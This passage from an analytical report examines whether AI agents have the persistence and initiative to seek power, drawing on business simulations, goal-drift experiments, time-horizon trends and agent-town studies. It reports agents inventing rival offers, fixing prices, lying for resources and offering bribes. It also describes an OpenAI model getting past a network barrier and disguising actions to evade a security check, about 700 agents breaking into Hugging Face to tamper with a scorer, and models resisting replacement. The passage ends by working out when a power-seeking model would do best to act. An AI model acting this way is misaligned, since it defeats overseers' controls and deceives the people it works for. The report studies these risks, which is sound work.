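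A radio station that Claude ran shows another limit. The station attracted listeners and sold a $250 advertising slot, but Claude spent money almost as soon as it came in, partly on new songs, and Petersson saw little sign of long-term investment. An agent like this could run a station indefinitely without accumulating the resources it would need to gain power.

Other behaviour in the simulations looks more like the start of an attempt to gain power. Petersson describes agents that fixed prices together and an agent that invented a rival supplier's offer to get a better deal. Fable found a way to make money that would also have left another operator dependent on a supply chain Fable controlled. Its assigned goal was to make money, and controlling the other operator was a means to that goal, as instrumental convergence would predict. It's hard to know how far this applies to real businesses,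 because Fable also considered refusing a refund on the ground that the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed.

### A year in an online shop

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people rather than with an estimate, as Vending-Bench 2 does. Three participants who had never run an online shop and eight language models each managed a simulated one for 365 days. Each started with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000, and could list up to 50 items from a catalogue of 98,843 real products. They could change their listings and prices twice a day. Managers had to connect refunds and bad reviews with decisions made weeks earlier.

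Each model ran three times in a simple scaffold called ReAct and three times in a fuller one called Hermes, for 48 runs in all. The last column in the table measures sustained effort as the share of decision periods in which the manager did anything during the quietest 30 days of each run.

| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Active periods in the quietest 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 217.6 | 100% |
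| Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes | 59.5 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Hermes | 52.9 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct | 40.9 | 99% |
| Program with fixed rules | 24.5 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 in Hermes | 24.0 | 18% |

The best combination of model and scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, earned 27.3% of what people earned on average. Its earnings varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than half the mean across the three runs. The same model earned only 20,700 yuan in ReAct, so its result in Hermes was partly due to the scaffold.

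Several models did less and less as the year went on. In Hermes, Qwen3.7-Max acted in 62% of decision periods early in the year and 37% late in it, and in ReAct it fell from 68% to 23%. A growing share of its actions were checks on suppliers, and it made fewer attempts to find new products or change prices. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, although it still had useful moves available, and it then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods. Giving up like this is the closest thing in these experiments to the lack of drive that sceptics expect.

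But staying busy didn't close the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct hardly missed a period all year and used its tools 7,257 times, compared with 8,311 for the people, yet it made less than a fifth as much money as they did. The program with fixed rules also checked the shop every day, removed products that weren't selling and filled the empty places from a daily market report, but it made only about a ninth as much as the people. So persistence, in the narrow sense of turning up, explains only some of the difference.

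The people changed what they sold, and their products matched demand much better in December and January than in June. As they made money, they tried more expensive goods and went back to cheap ones when an experiment failed. When a popular product drew too many complaints, they removed it and looked for a similar one to keep the customers. Most models either didn't trace the complaints to a product or didn't complete all of these steps.

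Sometimes an agent's notes made things worse. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 formed the theory that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. The theory was false in this simulation, because each product had its own demand, but the agent kept acting on it, and its range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. The agent behaved coherently, following one plan for most of a year, but better evidence should have changed the plan. Qwen3.7-Max made a simpler mistake on day 282, when it misremembered day 285 as the end of the year. It stopped filling empty places in the shop and corrected the error only after day 285 had passed.

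In a newer test, most models again did worse than a simple program. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five models each run 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. GPT-6.1 Sol beat a rule-based stock-control program in all three of its runs, averaging 309,000 yuan to the program's 211,000. None of the 12 runs by the other four models beat the program. All 15 runs made a profit, but in 13 of them assets grew more slowly late in the period than early on. The researchers note that weather, holidays and stock levels also changed, so they can't conclude that the agents got worse.

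One AutoVend run shows that an agent can recover from an error without learning from it. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of several sites when only three units were left in the warehouse. The simulator rejected the requests, and the agent sent the three units to one site. On day 168 it made the same mistake and corrected it the same way. This is one case, and Shi and colleagues don't claim to know how common it is. But in Yin and colleagues' model of repeated attempts, people improve by keeping what worked, and an agent that solved the same problem afresh every week would stagnate.

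### Drifting toward another goal

In the business tests, nobody tried to change the agents' goal. Goal drift, an agent's gradual move away from its assigned goal, is easier to study when something pulls the agent in another direction. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a fictional investment fund, Apex Capital. The opening instructions told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced it to choose between the two.

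In each simulated quarter, the agent also received material that pushed it toward the other goal, though none of it was an instruction to change goals. News articles reported that the fund was struggling or that its rivals were thriving, and investors and staff sent emails complaining about the fund's direction. Some messages were only distracting technical questions. Once the agent had begun to drift, it also saw articles praising its new strategy.

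The drift score compares the share of the budget that an agent put into the right stocks with the share it invested there when nobody was pressuring it. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2, and the maximum is 1. When the instructions only stated a goal of maximising profits, all four models drifted, with scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest. When the goal was to minimise emissions, the scores were between 0.25 and 0.37. Firmer instructions, which told the agent that the stated goal was its only goal, removed most of the drift.

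The messages that worked best appealed to the models' training to be helpful, honest and harmless. An email explaining how higher profits would help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand for change. An agent trained to be useful to people may therefore be easy to talk out of a long plan, at least for someone with a sympathetic cause.

The second experiment by Arike and colleagues bears more directly on power. It tested for intrinsification, in which an agent comes to treat a means as an end. The agent's lasting goal was to minimise emissions, but it was instructed to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that the fund had reached that size and go back to minimising emissions. Money is the standard example of an instrumental goal, so an agent that kept chasing profits would, in a functional sense, have started to want money for its own sake.

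In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the first phase had lasted 64 simulated quarters. Its only failure was not selling a few of its old holdings in the hardest cases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 quarters. In general, the models were worse at selling what they already held than at buying the right stocks.

Distance from the original instructions doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, the models drifted from their goal much less. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random words, drift grew with the number of these replies. This suggests that an agent tends to continue whatever pattern is in its own past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically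 significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

If the explanation is right, it both weakens and supports the sceptics' case. An agent that has spent a long time gathering resources might carry on because its record is full of gathering resources, even without ambition or an argument that more would help. But the same habit could make it continue a harmless activity, or leave it stuck in a routine that has stopped working.

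### How one agent's drift passes to another

Newer models drift much less under this pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with eight models and model variants, using strengthened instructions and the goal of maximising profits. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the others, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, showed almost no drift over 30 quarters.

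The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, by which time it had drifted from its goal, and had each newer model take over with the full transcript. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the same pressure when they started fresh, but now they mostly kept pursuing the wrong goal. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to making profits.

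Menon and colleagues also gave models transcripts in which GPT-4o mini had pursued emissions as a temporary goal and then failed to switch back properly. After a temporary phase of 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 always recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others invested their new money correctly but kept the old environmental stocks, although the instructions required them to use the whole budget. Like the models that Arike and colleagues tested, they were worse at reversing earlier actions than at choosing the right new ones.

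Long projects often pass from one agent to another, or from an older model to its replacement. A new manager who reads the old manager's files can usually tell if the company has strayed from its goal. A language model that takes over from an agent that has strayed may instead treat the transcript as evidence of how it is supposed to behave.

In a further test, the researchers kept the same model in charge but rewrote its original instructions after 15 quarters, changing its goal from profits to emissions. The standard versions of Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. So the same reliance on past behaviour that makes one agent lose its goal can make another keep pursuing a goal that its operator has withdrawn. This is a kind of persistence, but it doesn't meet the definition of functional goal persistence because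 the agent doesn't stop when it should.

How much agents drift depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages from administrators and the deaths of critically ill patients put pressure on the agent to abandon this rule. Most newer models kept to it, and nearly all of them returned to it after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund. Most people would hope that a nurse with such instructions would drift from them, so low drift here isn't obviously good.

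Agents that keep to their goals may also be more dangerous. Menon and colleagues note that agents currently fail to pursue goals steadily over long contexts, which limits what a deceptive agent could do. If developers fix goal drift to make agents more useful, they will remove that limit. In all these experiments, the agent chose between two clear goals, and each test was run five to 20 times, so the results are a better guide to how drift happens than to how often it would happen in a real company.

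### Measuring the distance to a ten-year task

The business and drift tests each follow an agent through one kind of work. METR's task time horizon measures how large a job a model can finish across many kinds. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives horizons at 50% success of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in May, at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

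The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, though estimates of the rate differ. Menon and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that it had doubled every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each estimated a doubling time of about four months.

If gaining great power, starting with none, takes ten years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year, the task is 20,000 hours long, or 1,250 times the 16-hour horizon. The horizon would have to double about 10.3 times to reach that length. This would take about 41 months if it doubled every four months, 30 months if it doubled every 89 days, and six years if it doubled every seven months.

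This calculation is not a forecast. The starting point is uncertain, because METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The data don't cover the ten doublings that follow, and the trend has already changed speed at least once. Chen and colleagues add that researchers dispute whether tasks are comparable across generations of models, and whether success on a benchmark carries over to messier work.

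The 50% success rate matters even more. Imagine dividing the 20,000 hours into 1,250 stretches of 16 hours, any one of which could end the project if it went wrong. For an even chance of getting through them all, the agent would need a success rate r in each stretch such that

r^1,250 = 0.5, which gives r ≈ 0.9994

To complete the task, the agent could fail in no more than about one in 1,800 stretches. An agent that succeeds half the time would, on average, first fail in the second stretch.

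That calculation is too pessimistic, because most failures on the way to power aren't fatal. Churchill's career survived ten years out of office. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can manage with a much lower success rate, so its chances depend heavily on whether it recovers. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered when it eventually reread its email, but most of the models that broke down in the first vending simulation never did.

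Finally, the horizon measures the size of a task, so an agent could run for a month on jobs that would each take a person ten minutes and still have a short horizon. Simulated time can also mislead. Runs in the original Vending-Bench covered months of trading but took only five to ten hours, and a year in MerchantBench consists of 730 decision periods. Nobody has observed an agent keeping to one goal for ten calendar years.

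## Trying again when blocked and acting without instructions

An agent can be perfectly coherent and still give up at the first obstacle, or finish its job and never look for another. Two more parts of drive, tenacity and initiative, therefore need separate tests. Tenacity means continuing after an obstacle, by retrying or trying something else. Initiative means setting goals that nobody assigned.

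People often have tenacity without initiative, or the reverse. A courier who finds nobody at home, tries the neighbours and finally tracks the customer down at work is tenacious, but someone else assigned the delivery. Someone who starts a novel and a campaign for a new bus route, then drops both when they get difficult, has initiative but not much tenacity. Gaining power without anyone's direction would take both, because an agent would have to decide to start and then get past defeats.

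Persistence and initiative can occur separately in software as well. A program that reruns until a test passes is persistent in a crude way but has no initiative. Some agents in the AI Village, a public project that gives several AI models computers of their own, have shown initiative without persistence. According to Indytrendy's *Bot on earth?*, which covers a year of the project, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 left assigned tasks such as playing online games and started spreadsheets to track which agents were winning. They got little further than formatting the header rows.

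### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the clearest account of models becoming more persistent. It describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which disproved a conjecture in geometry. When earlier models ran into a restriction on what they could access, they stopped and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around the restriction.

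In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules ask entrants to submit their work publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a way past the barrier meant to keep it off the outside internet, and submitted its work. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it in their own.

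In another case, a security check blocked the model from recovering other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve. The model disguised what it was doing to get past the check, and told the user so in its comments.

The model didn't choose its aim in either case. In the contest, it had two conflicting instructions and followed the one that required it to break a barrier. This shows tenacity but little initiative. Getting past the barrier was itself an aim that nobody had assigned, which suggests some initiative. But the model adopted it only as a means to submitting its work, and there is no sign in OpenAI's account that it wanted outside access for anything else.

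In some cases that look like defiance, the model may have forgotten its instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their instructions for longer. It paused access to the model after these incidents, then restored limited access with a monitor that watches each run from start to finish and can stop it. It reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. These examples come from inside the developer's own company, and they are good evidence that a model can be much more tenacious than its predecessors. They don't show how common the behaviour is, because OpenAI gives no figures for how often the model kept trying or broke an instruction.

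### Ambition or over-commitment

The attack on Hugging Face raises the same question on a larger scale. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary of the report that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that the most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted the solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and equipment they could share. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that the investigators call "highly-persistent".

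The agents may have been over-committed, trying so hard to pass a test that they treated anything useful as permissible. Or they may have been ambitious, in the functional sense of wanting more access or control than the task needed, or still wanting it after the task was over. Either kind of agent would break into a computer that held something useful, so the break-in alone can't show which kind these were, but seeing how they behave in different circumstances might.

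| What investigators could do | What an over-committed agent would do | What an ambitious agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Give it an honest solution halfway through | Use the solution and abandon the break-in | Use the solution and keep the access |
| Cancel the task | Stop | Carry on, or hold on to what it has gained |
| Offer it control that can't help with the task | Ignore the offer | Take it, even at some cost to its score |
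| Give it an unrelated task, with its old notes | Leave the old access alone | Use the access again |

Cancelling the task is the least reliable of these tests. In the investment experiments, some models kept pursuing an old goal after the researchers rewrote their instructions, which looks more like habit than ambition. An agent that expected the tests could also behave well on all of them.

METR has asked for something similar. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether the agent would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The question about training is useful but wouldn't settle the matter, because training that rewards passing tests could produce over-commitment, or it could produce a desire for access itself, the way a program trained to open chests learned to collect keys.

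The evidence so far favours over-commitment as the explanation. The agents' most common reason was about the test. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried hard to deceive the scorer. These reasons come from the agents' written reasoning, which may leave things out.

One finding that fits less well is that some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. An agent that cared only about its own score had no reason to do that unless it already expected to fail. Many did expect to fail, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify any agent that had visibly cheated. Even so, an agent that gives up its run to help the others is serving a wider aim than its assigned task. It is also acting against self-preservation, one of the first things that instrumental convergence predicts.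 The agent that set up the message board they used to cooperate had judged its own task impossible to solve honestly, and it passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. The effort therefore continued after one agent's attempt, but its aim was still to pass the test.

### Thirteen agents on an island

Initiative is harder to observe than tenacity, because an agent with a task always has something to do. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put each of 13 agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, alone on a simulated island for 30 hours with no task, goal or score. The island had hills, a tall pillar called the Spire, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents saw it only as text and had six commands for moving about and handling objects.

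The agents climbed, stacked cubes into towers, and laid out patterns on the ground. One hung up the ring and played basketball by throwing cubes through it, then bowled the rock at cubes arranged like pins. Several ran experiments. Agent 9 noticed that a block thrown in mid-jump went unusually high and guessed that the block inherited the thrower's speed. It tested this by throwing a block while falling, and the block didn't go as high. The researchers hadn't known that their simulator allowed this.

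They also set their own standards. Agent 10 reviewed its record of 50 juggling catches, decided that the catches had been too quick to count, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. It is hard to describe this without saying that the agent had an aim, one that nobody had assigned.

In the same runs, copies of one model differed a lot in tenacity. Agent 9 had recorded that it couldn't set the rock down, but it later tried again at a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock as a step to reach the top of the Spire. Agent 12 recorded that jumping barely lifted it and that climbing was a dead end, and advised itself not to waste time on it. Jumping worked for the others, but this false note kept Agent 12 off every raised platform for 30 hours, and so from half the island. It did persist at drawing with cubes, an activity it chose itself. It spent most of its time on this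 and made a figure in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking its notes each time for a shape it hadn't done.

The agents later benefited from what they had chosen to do. Cloos and colleagues gave them four assigned tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had never seen the island. In one task, the experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Both groups used the same model weights, so the difference came from the notes. When the researchers deleted every mention of one technique from an agent's notes, the agent did worse on the task that needed it.

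### How much of the initiative came from the set-up

The instructions were not neutral. A file describing the agent's character included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily," and also said that the agent loved exploring. UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* concludes that the situation largely prompted the agents to behave as people would.

Cloos and colleagues tested this by running five more agents without the file and with a much shorter opening prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, which is reasonable evidence that describing the agent as curious didn't produce the behaviour, though five runs could easily miss a moderate effect. The five agents also still had the memory files, which contained instructions to record techniques and to mark guesses as hypotheses until they had checked them. The agents read these instructions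 every hour, and the instructions implied fairly plainly that experimenting was part of what they do.

The agents also got a good deal of help to keep going. They often ended their turn as if they had finished, and each time the software replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." In early trials, agents became less active after a few hours and fell into idle loops, so the researchers restarted them every hour with only their notes and reset the island. Sometimes an agent answered the reminders with a single full stop and did nothing, which the researchers count as resting.

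Jerry Kaplan's picture of an AI that sits waiting for input is therefore half right about these agents. Without the scaffold's automatic reply, they would have stopped, probably within the first hour. But the agents came up with the towers and the bowling themselves, since the reply mentioned neither.

How much initiative an agent had also depended on the model. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with the full set of instructions, did far less than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and as a group they spent a larger share of their time resting or tidying their files than the Claude agents. None of the Kimi agents recorded laying a pattern on the ground. The models in the potion-brewing game differed in a similar way, so whether language models set their own aims seems to vary by model.

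Whether any of this was play is disputed. Cloos and colleagues argue that it had the outward marks of play, such as self-imposed rules and make-believe, but leave open whether the agents enjoyed anything. Another Claude model scored the transcripts for playfulness, which is a weakness because a judge from the same family may share the agents' idea of what play looks like. A cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose comments UNN relays from MIT Technology Review, was impressed and thought the models might be playing. She didn't think the paper established this, and wanted more evidence about the mental functions behind the behaviour. Her doubt matters less for the question of drive, because an agent that invents a project and carries it out has shown initiative whether or not it was playing.

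### Open-ended aims over days and weeks

Thirty hours is short, and the hourly resets split it into one-hour sessions. The AI Village has given agents loosely defined goals for longer periods. Its *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes a week in which seven agents, each with its own computer, had to complete as many games as possible, working three hours a day. They could choose the games, and they won none. GPT-5 picked a game within a minute and played it for the rest of the week.

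GPT-5's behavior that week is hard to reconcile with the report that it loses focus and drifts into making spreadsheets. Perhaps a model can have both faults, sticking with a poor choice in one setting and abandoning a good one in another. In either case, it was bad at judging when to carry on.

The longest of these runs lasted 15 days and came from Emergence AI, a start-up that makes AI for businesses (Angelo, 2026, in Fortune), which was testing its own product. *Emergence World*, by company employees Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), reports on five simulated towns with ten agents each. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of models. Every agent had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, but the town as a whole had no goal. Agents lost energy over time and died if it ran out, so they had to keep taking actions that earned more. They could also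 propose laws and vote on them at a town hall, and a vote could remove an agent or change the rules.

The towns began with the same roles, rules and resources. The table gives the results for the four towns that each used a single model. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks.

| Model running the town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Public posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 249 |
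| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 281 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 12 |

The Grok town destroyed itself in about four days. *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own announcement, reports that the agents in the GPT-5-mini town failed to take the actions they needed to survive and that all of them were dead within seven days. Akkil and colleagues describe these agents as acting without coordinating. Proposals reached the town hall, but nobody voted on any of them.

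This bears on Heylighen's idea that the need to stay alive gives organisms their drive. The GPT-5-mini agents had a simulated version of that need but didn't work to meet it, while the agents in two other towns all survived under the same pressure. So a simulated need for energy is not enough by itself to give a language model drive. But GPT-5-mini is a small, cheap model, and its agents may not have understood how to earn energy, in which case they lacked skill rather than drive.

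The town experiments have other limits. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say that the broad pattern held, but they publish figures from one representative run. All the models were versions chosen to save money. The company designed the simulation, chose the measures and reported the results. The agents also had assigned roles and ready-made tools for arson and theft, so setting fire to a building there is weaker evidence of what an agent wants than it would be elsewhere.

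### Whether any of them sought power

The towns are the best place to look for power-seeking, because they contained other agents, scarce resources and a government. Agents in every town except GPT-5-mini's lied to get resources. An agent would announce that it was out of credits and would shut down, and ask several others for help, even though the records showed that it had credits to spend. The Claude town, which had no crimes, had the most confirmed cases, with 18.

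The agents also tried to buy influence but rarely followed through. In the Grok town alone, they made about 25 explicit offers to trade something for a vote and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two vote trades, and in one of them the agent that received payment returned it and disowned the deal. No bribe succeeded, usually because the promised money never arrived or the target voted the other way. An agent that offers a bribe and then forgets to pay it shows some initiative but too little persistence to gain anything from it.

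The setting partly prompted these attempts, since a shortage of energy gave the agents a reason to want credits and the town hall gave them a reason to want votes. Not every agent tried to keep what it had, and in the mixed town, one called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

On the island, there was nobody to have power over, and the hourly reset wiped out anything an agent had gathered. Agent 9 discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced new cubes without limit, was excited about how much it could now build, and used the cubes to spell its name. Agents reached beyond the island only in early trials, before the researchers had sealed them off. Some read the code that defined their world, or came across other agents' runs and began to interact with them, and some worked out that they were in an experiment and made notes about what it was testing. They went further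 than anyone intended, apparently out of curiosity, but Cloos and colleagues don't report that any agent tried to control anything.

No agent in these runs set out, unprompted, to gain power and kept at it for a long period. The closest case in scale, the attack on Hugging Face, lasted days and grew out of an assigned test. This is evidence against the idea that current agents have such a drive by default, but it is mild because the runs were short and most offered little power to gain. The most persistent models also had tasks, and nobody in these accounts left one without a task for weeks in a place where it could have gained control over others.

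## Fatigue, ageing and death in people, and their counterparts in AI

The agents in Emergence AI's simulated towns ran for 15 days, and nobody has yet followed an agent for years. Human careers last much longer, but people who want power get tired, grow old, lose office and die. An AI agent without those limits might need less drive than a person to gain as much power.

### How much people can work

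During the First World War, the British government suspended its limits on working hours in weapons factories, and some men worked more than 90 hours a week. A government committee sent investigators to compare workers' hours with their output. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed the investigators' records, including 122 weekly observations from one large factory.

Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70. Working the same number of hours without a day of rest cut output by about 10%. Pencavel estimated that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days.

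These figures may understate fatigue, because people too ill to work dropped out of them. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, argues that a long week also harms the next week's work by leaving too little time to recover. Politics is very different from making shells, and a politician's output is much harder to measure. But if politicians tire in a similar way, an ambitious one can't get far ahead by working longer hours than a rival who already works 56.

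### Reaching office, losing it and dying in it

Most national leaders are no longer young. The median age of the sitting leaders of 186 countries was 63, according to Pew Research Center's *As Trump turns 80, who are the oldest* (2026). They were younger when they took office, in some cases much younger. Cameroon's Paul Biya, 93, had been president for nearly 44 years. The youngest leader, Nepal's Balen Shah, was 36.

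Few leaders stay in office as long as Biya. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) covers 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They had 1,294 separate periods in office, so the average period can't have lasted more than about 5.6 years. Leaders who illegally extend their own rule (an "autocoup") stay for about 10.8 more years on average, according to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*. Age may also make office harder to keep. Improta and Mannoni found that, in 21 democracies, governments with younger prime ministers were less likely to end early by political choice.

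Death ended relatively few of these careers. Of the 1,108 leaders, 77 died in office from natural causes or accidents, assassins killed 28, and 21 died during coups. For someone who already has power, losing office is therefore a bigger risk than dying in it. Death is probably a bigger obstacle for people still trying to reach the top, because it limits how many attempts they get.

Jones and Olken studied economic growth around the deaths of 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, all the cases for which they had enough data. Leaders can lose elections because of a recession, but these deaths come at more or less random times, so if growth changes afterwards, the change of leader is probably the cause. Between the five years before each death and the five years after it, growth changed more than it usually did in those countries. This was still true when they left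 out the first year or two after the death, so the change wasn't just short-lived turmoil.

Jones and Olken found that growth changed after autocrats died, but they found no detectable change after democratic leaders died. In China, for example, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after he died. Across all 57 deaths, the average change was close to zero, because growth rose in some countries and fell in others. Neither the leader's age nor his time in office predicted the direction of the change, so the study gives little sign that leaders get worse at running an economy as they get older.

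An autocrat's policies, then, often end when he dies. Jones and Olken's test uses economic growth, which is a crude measure of what a leader was trying to do. Growth may also not change if a leader's successor resembles him, however much the leader mattered, and this limit of the test matters for AI.

### What an AI agent escapes

A week has 168 hours, so an agent that never stopped would work more than three times as many hours as a person at the 49-hour threshold. Working no faster than a person, it would finish the 20,000-hour climb to power imagined earlier in about 2.3 years instead of ten. That assumes the agent can do the steps one after another, without waiting for an election or for somebody to retire.

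Agents in Emergence AI's towns have been documented working for days on end. This shows that software can keep agents going that long, but not that they would do difficult work the whole time.

It is less certain that AI agents don't get bored than that they don't need sleep. Several of the agents on the simulated island and in the online shops became less active over time. Nobody knows whether anything like boredom caused this, but it affected their work in much the same way.

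AI differs from people most in how easily it can be copied. A politician takes decades to develop her judgement and can teach others only part of it. Copying a language model means copying a file of weights, and each copy starts with the same abilities and tendencies as the original. Copies can also work at the same time, as the 700 or so agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did. But what one copy learns while working stays in its own context window or notes, so the others don't benefit unless they receive those notes.

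A file also has no natural lifespan, and a backup can replace a damaged copy. But the file does nothing until someone runs it.

### What wears out or ends an AI agent

The nearest thing AI has to fatigue is the decline in the quality of a model's work as its context window fills. Old messages, failed attempts and documents pile up, and the model may lose track of its original instructions, as OpenAI's models did during long runs. Restarting the model with a short set of notes works a little like a night's sleep, but takes seconds. Unlike a person after sleep, the restarted agent relies entirely on its notes, so a false one can mislead it, as happened to Agent 12 on the island.

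An AI model's nearest equivalent to death is retirement, when its developer stops offering it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's notices to developers give retirement dates for the two companies' models. In the table, each model's life is counted from the date in its name, which is usually close to its release.

| Model | Date in its name | Retirement date | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
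| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 30 months |

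Companies remove some models from their own apps even sooner. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after their release. Developers could still use them through OpenAI's programming interface.

Retirement is less final for an AI model than death is for a person. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic commits to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before they retire and records any preferences they express, without promising to act on them. It went further for Claude Opus 3, keeping the model available to paying users after retirement and giving it a place to publish weekly essays, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments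 for Claude Opus 3*.

Anthropic doesn't promise to do this for every model, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. Heylighen's point about the data centre applies here, since an AI agent runs only while somebody pays for the hardware and electricity. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. An agent could also stay in use by earning more than it costs, or by running on computers that its developer doesn't control. Anthropic says its experiments suggest that small models may be able to copy themselves onto devices such as Android televisions and smart ovens within months. Such a model would be far from able to rival a government, but it would be hard to retire.

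Retraining can remove a model's goal while the model stays in use. Developers adjust weights to remove behaviour they dislike, and they can also change a model's attitude to its own replacement. Anthropic says that part of dealing with models that resist replacement is training them to see it more positively. An agent might therefore lose a long-term aim and have no memory of losing it.

### Adding survival to the discounting formula

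The earlier formula, M × δ^T, counted the risk of being replaced as part of the yearly discount factor, δ. It is more useful to separate the two, because patience and survival can change independently. If the agent has a chance s of surviving each year, a payoff M times larger than the immediate one, T years away, is worth

M × (δs)^T

times as much as the immediate payoff. As before, the agent should wait only if the result is above 1. The table uses M = 100 and δ = 0.95, for a ten-year route to power and for the 2.3 years that it might take an agent working without a break.

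| Yearly chance of survival (s) | Value after 10 years | Value after 2.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 54 | 87 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 18 |

A yearly survival chance of 0.99 is roughly that of a man of about 60 in a rich country, so ageing and death give most people little reason to abandon a ten-year plan. An agent with a yearly chance of 0.5 would do far better to take the immediate payoff, since the ten-year plan is worth pursuing only above about 0.66. If the plan took only 2.3 years, however, even that agent should wait, provided that it was sure of success.

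The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, but the risk of retirement rises as a model ages. Anthropic plans to keep its current models for at least a year after release, and few of either company's models have lasted three years. A plan that succeeds within six months of release faces little risk from retirement, while a ten-year plan would outlast every model in the table. A model released today that wanted power for itself would therefore have a strong reason to act quickly or not try at all.

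### Successors that share the goal

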